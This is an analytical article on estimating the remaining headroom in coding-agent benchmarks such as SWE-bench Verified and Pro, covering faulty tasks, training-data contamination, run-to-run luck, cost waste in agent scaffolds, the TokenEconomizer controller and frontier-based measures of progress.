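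In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests require details that the task description never mentions. One task asks for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, and its tests import a function called get_annotation. A correct fix that uses any other name for that function fails. In another 26, the tests check for extra features. For example, one task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two other bugs.

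Models can pass some of the 82 faulty tasks. If they couldn't, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best published score at the time, 80.9%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 faulty tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently with help from its training data. In one case, the tests required a parameter that wasn't in the task description, and the model's reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. If the model with the top score also passed 31 faulty tasks, it failed about 11% of the others.

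| Reference point for a score of 80.9% | Headroom |
|---|---|
| All 500 tasks | 19.1 points |
| A ceiling of 83.6%, if the faulty tasks are impossible | 2.7 points |
| The 418 other tasks, if 31 passes came from faulty ones | about 11 points |

The 418 tasks may have problems too, because the engineers reviewed only tasks that o3 had trouble with. A task with tests that are too lenient would look easy, so the engineers would not have reviewed it. Every model OpenAI probed could also reproduce, from memory, the accepted fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's identification number. Scores could therefore approach 100% without agents getting better at understanding code.

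OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The pass rate of leading models on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. In one review, investigator agents judged 200 of these broken, with a researcher making the final decision. In another, software engineers judged 249 broken, with five engineers reviewing each task. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

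Subtracting 30% from a perfect score doesn't give a valid ceiling, because some faults make tasks easier. The best models already score ten points above the ceiling of about 70% that this would give. The engineers' most common complaint was lenient tests, which accept incomplete fixes and affected 9.4% of the benchmark.

The published numbers still limit how much improvement could be left. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 passes came from broken tasks. The engineers' count leaves 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 passes came from broken ones. The model may have passed every sound task. If it instead passed every broken task, its pass rate on the sound ones would be 73% by the first count and 70% by the second. The room for improvement on sound tasks is therefore between zero and 30 points. OpenAI could narrow this range by publishing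 a score for the sound tasks alone.

Models that copy the answers also make the remaining room for improvement look smaller. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Grading errors and refusals make the room for improvement look larger. When the HAL team corrected the grading of CORE-Bench Hard, the gap to 100% for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code fell from 22 points to 4.5. On SWE Atlas, refusals account for part of the gap.

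### The best result on each task by any agent

Another reference point is the share of tasks that at least one agent has solved. HAL's task-by-task charts show this in an "any agent" row, which the site describes as a sign of how saturated the benchmark is. The row leaves out tasks that no agent has solved, whether they are faulty or just very hard. The difference between this share and the best single agent's pass rate seems to show how much a user could gain by choosing the right agent for each task.

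However, much of that difference can be luck. The leaderboard for the 50-task benchmark has 33 entries. Suppose each of them has a 5% chance of passing a certain hard task. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95³³ ≈ 0.82

With 20 such tasks, the "any agent" row would count about 16 as solved, though each agent would solve only one on average. Running one agent 33 times would produce the same row, even though there would be no other agent to choose from.

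The runs on this leaderboard vary enough that the way they are combined matters. Claude Opus 4.1 with the SWE-agent scaffold has two runs, with pass rates of 54% and 68%, a difference of seven tasks. Their average is 61%, but counting a task as solved if either run passed it would give at least 68%, and probably more.

A fairer estimate uses separate runs for choosing and for scoring:

1. Run every agent on every task twice.
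2. For each task, pick an agent that passed in the first run. If several did, or none did, pick one of them at random.
3. Score only the second run of the chosen agent.
4. Compare the result with the second-run score of the agent that did best overall in the first run.

If three agents each have an independent 50% chance of passing any task, at least one of them will pass about 87.5% of the tasks in a first run. That suggests 37.5 points of headroom over any single agent. But if the agents chosen for each task from those results run again, they will pass only about 50%, because choosing between identical agents gains nothing. The real gain is probably small on SWE-bench Verified, where the strongest model solves most of what the weaker ones solve and trained routers have gained at most about a point.

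### Waste that agents could avoid

Some headroom is in cost, when an agent could reach the same result with less work. Hu and colleagues looked for waste in 1,200 attempts by the four configurations priced earlier, on 300 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They counted three behaviours:

- *Re-reading* is opening code that an earlier step had already shown in full. They ignored reads of fewer than five lines.
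- *Rewriting scripts* is generating a new script that is nearly the same as an earlier one. Two scripts counted as similar if the lines they share made up at least 60% of all the different lines in both.
- *Rerunning tests* is running the same tests again with no new change to the code. The last run before each change didn't count as waste.

In one Django task, Claude Code spent 17% of the cost on these behaviours. The main agent re-read 105 lines that a subagent had already read, wrote four similar test scripts, and ran one test eight times, hitting the same error each time. The attempt still passed. The averages over all tasks, as shares of cost, were:

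| Configuration | Re-reading | Rewriting scripts | Rerunning tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 6.9% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Sonnet 4.6 | 8.4% | 9.6% | 3.2% | 21.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax-M3 | 7.9% | 8.9% | 5.4% | 22.1% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Qwen-3.5 Plus | 11.4% | 7.9% | 3.4% | 22.8% |

With the same main model, the waste was three times as large in mini-SWE-agent as in Claude Code. mini-SWE-agent's shell commands often return code without line numbers and give little feedback on edits, so the model re-reads the code. Claude Code's tools provide both the line numbers and the feedback. Half of Claude Code's re-reading came from delegation, because a subagent returns a summary and the main agent then has to open the code itself.

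Hu and colleagues tried three remedies on 200 other tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 100 from SWE-bench Pro. The first was CodeGraph, a tool that lets the agent look up functions and their dependencies directly. It cut Claude Code's re-reading on the Pro tasks by 76% but raised the cost by 12%. Each query returned far more text than an ordinary read, and the main model took over reading that cheaper subagents had done. CodeGraph clearly raised the cost in four of the eight combinations of configuration and benchmark, and never lowered it by more than chance could explain.

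For the second remedy, a model studied each configuration's past attempts and wrote 23 to 41 rules for it. These rules clearly lowered the cost in three of the eight combinations, by up to 22%. The third remedy was seven general principles that the researchers wrote themselves, such as reusing a script instead of writing a similar one. It worked best, clearly lowering the cost in six combinations. The table gives the change in cost and in pass rate for three of the configurations.

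| Configuration | 200 Verified tasks | 100 Pro tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | −13.9%, −1.5 points | −1.5%, −2.3 points |
| mini-SWE-agent, Sonnet 4.6 | −41.7%, +0.5 points | −33.0%, no change |
| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax-M3 | −16.0%, −2.2 points | −7.9%, +2.0 points |

An agent can save more than the share of cost that the researchers labelled as waste. For mini-SWE-agent with Sonnet 4.6, the saving was about twice that share. Skipping a step also saves the cost of resending its output on every later call, and it can prevent follow-up work, such as working out why a repeated test failed.

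The savings were smaller on Pro, probably in part because the researchers had derived the principles from SWE-bench Verified attempts. Most of the remedy results come from a single run, so the researchers judged them against the variation between repeated runs of the unmodified agents. By that standard, the only clear loss in pass rate was Claude Code's 1.5-point drop on Verified. The remedy saved 7 or 8 cents per task there, so the trade is worthwhile only if each additional failure costs less than about $5.

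### Savings from an outside controller

*TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests a program that runs alongside an unmodified agent and learns from its earlier tasks in the same codebase. An initial study of 60 tasks found three sources of avoidable cost. Agents repeatedly rediscovered the same facts about a project, such as how to run its tests. They received descriptions of 23 tools on every turn, though three tools accounted for 98% of the calls. The ten failed attempts, 17% of the total, accounted for 32% of the spending.

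TokenEconomizer does something about each of these:

1. It has a model draft one-line tips from earlier attempts and adds a tip to the prompt once several tasks that changed different files have confirmed it. A contradiction counts for more than a confirmation, and old evidence counts for less. The program drops a tip when the balance becomes negative.
2. It removes tools that the agent hasn't used for a number of tasks or that a model judges irrelevant. From time to time it restores them all, in case it was wrong.
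3. It watches for long attempts and repeated errors. If a model judges the agent to be stuck, the program tells it to try something else, and stops the attempt if that doesn't work.

The main test used 277 SWE-bench tasks from six Python projects, in the order in which they arose, with three runs of each of five pairings of agent and model. The cost fell by 18.4% to 30.9%, including the controller's own model calls. The pass rate rose in four pairings and fell by one point in the fifth, Claude Code with Opus 4.8. For that pairing, the researchers also tried lowering the effort setting:

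| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Change in cost | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | | 74.0% |
| Medium effort | −16.8% | 72.2% |
| Low effort | −31.0% | 70.4% |
| High effort with TokenEconomizer | −30.9% | 73.0% |

TokenEconomizer saved as much money as the low effort setting but lost 1.0 point instead of 3.6. Some of the agent's spending was therefore not producing more passes, and a frontier drawn from effort settings alone would not have shown this.

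Combining remedies saves less than the sum of their separate savings. With Opus 4.8, the tips alone saved 14.3%, removing tools saved 17.7% and stopping stuck attempts saved 5.4%. All three together saved 30.9%, less than their sum of 37.4%. Nobody has combined TokenEconomizer with the principles from Hu and colleagues, but the two overlap, since both tell the agent how to run the tests and try to break unproductive loops. Adding their best savings would therefore overstate how much improvement is left.

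The gain also depends on the work. In five of the six projects, the controller cost more than it saved at first, but its savings exceeded its cost by the sixth task. On a security benchmark with short tasks, each in a different project, it saved only 6% to 9%. The controller also estimated the normal length from attempts that the benchmark's grader had marked successful, so a team would need its own way to tell success from failure.

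### How fast the frontier moves

Past movement of the frontier gives some idea of what new models might bring. Erol and colleagues measure it with the *frontier cost-of-pass*. For each problem, they take the lowest cost per success among all the models released so far and a human expert, then average over the problems. They fit this curve to the result:

*V*(*t*) = *a* e^(−*bt*) + *c*

Here *t* is the time in months, *c* is the floor that the cost approaches, and *a* is the starting cost above that floor. The part above the floor halves every ln 2 / *b* months. Between May 2024 and February 2025, this halving time was 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 7.1 months on the harder AIME problems.

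Only the part of the cost above the floor halves. If *a* is $8 and *c* is $2, a problem costs $10 at the start. With a halving time of 7.1 months, it costs $6 after 7.1 months and $4 after 14.2 months, and it never falls below $2.

These rates come from ten models and nine months of mathematics, so they are a weak basis for predictions about coding agents. The measure also can't rise, because adding a model to the list can never increase the lowest cost. Some of its fall may be luck, because a new model that is no better will still look cheapest on some problems by chance. The "any agent" row is too high for the same reason.

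The study is more useful for showing where the progress came from. Without reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the frontier cost on AIME would have been about five times as high. Taking the majority answer from several attempts by existing models did not lower the frontier cost on any of the six benchmarks. The frontier moved mainly because of new models, and nobody could have predicted that from the distances between the old ones.

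### The area under a frontier

Cost per success favours cheap agents, and a change in the top score ignores them. *Hypervolume* takes in the whole frontier. With two measures, it is the area that the frontier covers on a chart of pass rate against cost, up to a chosen spending limit *L*. For frontier configurations with costs *c*₁ < *c*₂ < … < *c*ₙ and pass rates *p*₁ < *p*₂ < … < *p*ₙ,

area = [*p*₁(*c*₂ − *c*₁) + *p*₂(*c*₃ − *c*₂) + … + *p*ₙ(*L* − *c*ₙ)] / *L*

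Dividing by *L* gives the average, over all budgets up to the limit, of the best pass rate that each budget can buy.

As a small example, the table shows the best pass rate on the 50-task leaderboard for each budget, first with models released up to August 2025, and then after adding Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (October).

| Budget for all 50 tasks | Models to August 2025 | Models to October 2025 |
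|---|---|---|
| Below $4.72 | 0% | 0% |
| $4.72 to $65.31 | 24% | 24% |
| $65.31 to $117.43 | 24% | 44% |
| $117.43 to $162.93 | 26% | 44% |
| $162.93 to $248.46 | 46% | 46% |
| $248.46 to $259.20 | 50% | 50% |
| $259.20 to $463.90 | 54% | 54% |
| $463.90 to $500 | 54% | 72% |

With a $500 limit, the area rises 5.0 points, from 42.7% to 47.7%. The highest pass rate within the limit rises 18 points, but only for users willing to spend at least $463.90. Users with budgets between $163 and $464 gain nothing.

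The result depends heavily on the cost limit. With $1,000 instead of $500, the area rises from 48.4% to 59.9%, a gain of 11.5 points, because the extra $500 counts entirely in Sonnet 4.5's favour. Luck also affects the result. The better of Opus 4.1's two runs was seven points above their average, and if Sonnet 4.5's single run was equally lucky, the gain at the $1,000 limit would be 7.8 points. HAL also leaves out the discount for repeated text, so many of the costs are too high, and including the discount would move the steps.

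### How to state headroom

A useful estimate of headroom gives a reader enough information to repeat the comparison:

1. **Name the reference point.** It could be the best current agent, a perfect score on the sound tasks, the same agent without waste, or last year's frontier. For a perfect score, also report how many tasks are faulty and in which direction the faults push the score.
2. **Name the measure and what stays the same.** "30% better" could mean more tasks passed at the same cost or the same tasks at a lower cost. Use percentage points for pass rates and percentages for money, and avoid percentages of an invented score.
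3. **Give an interval.** For a pass rate *p* on *n* tasks, the 95% margin is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Sonnet 4.5's 72% on 50 tasks has a margin of 12 points, so its distance to a perfect score is 28 points, give or take 12. When comparing two agents on the same tasks, use the paired difference instead.
4. **Split it by difficulty level.** In the earlier example of 80 easy and 20 hard tasks, Agent A failed 26 tasks, and 18 of them were hard. Halving its failures on easy tasks would add four points to the average, while halving them on hard ones would add nine.

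The main result for TokenEconomizer comes close to meeting these requirements. On 277 tasks from six Python projects, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 can cost 30.9% less than at its high-effort setting, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points over three runs and a pass rate one point lower. Li and colleagues break the savings down by project instead of difficulty. Across all five pairings, the savings range from 5.2% to 40.1%.
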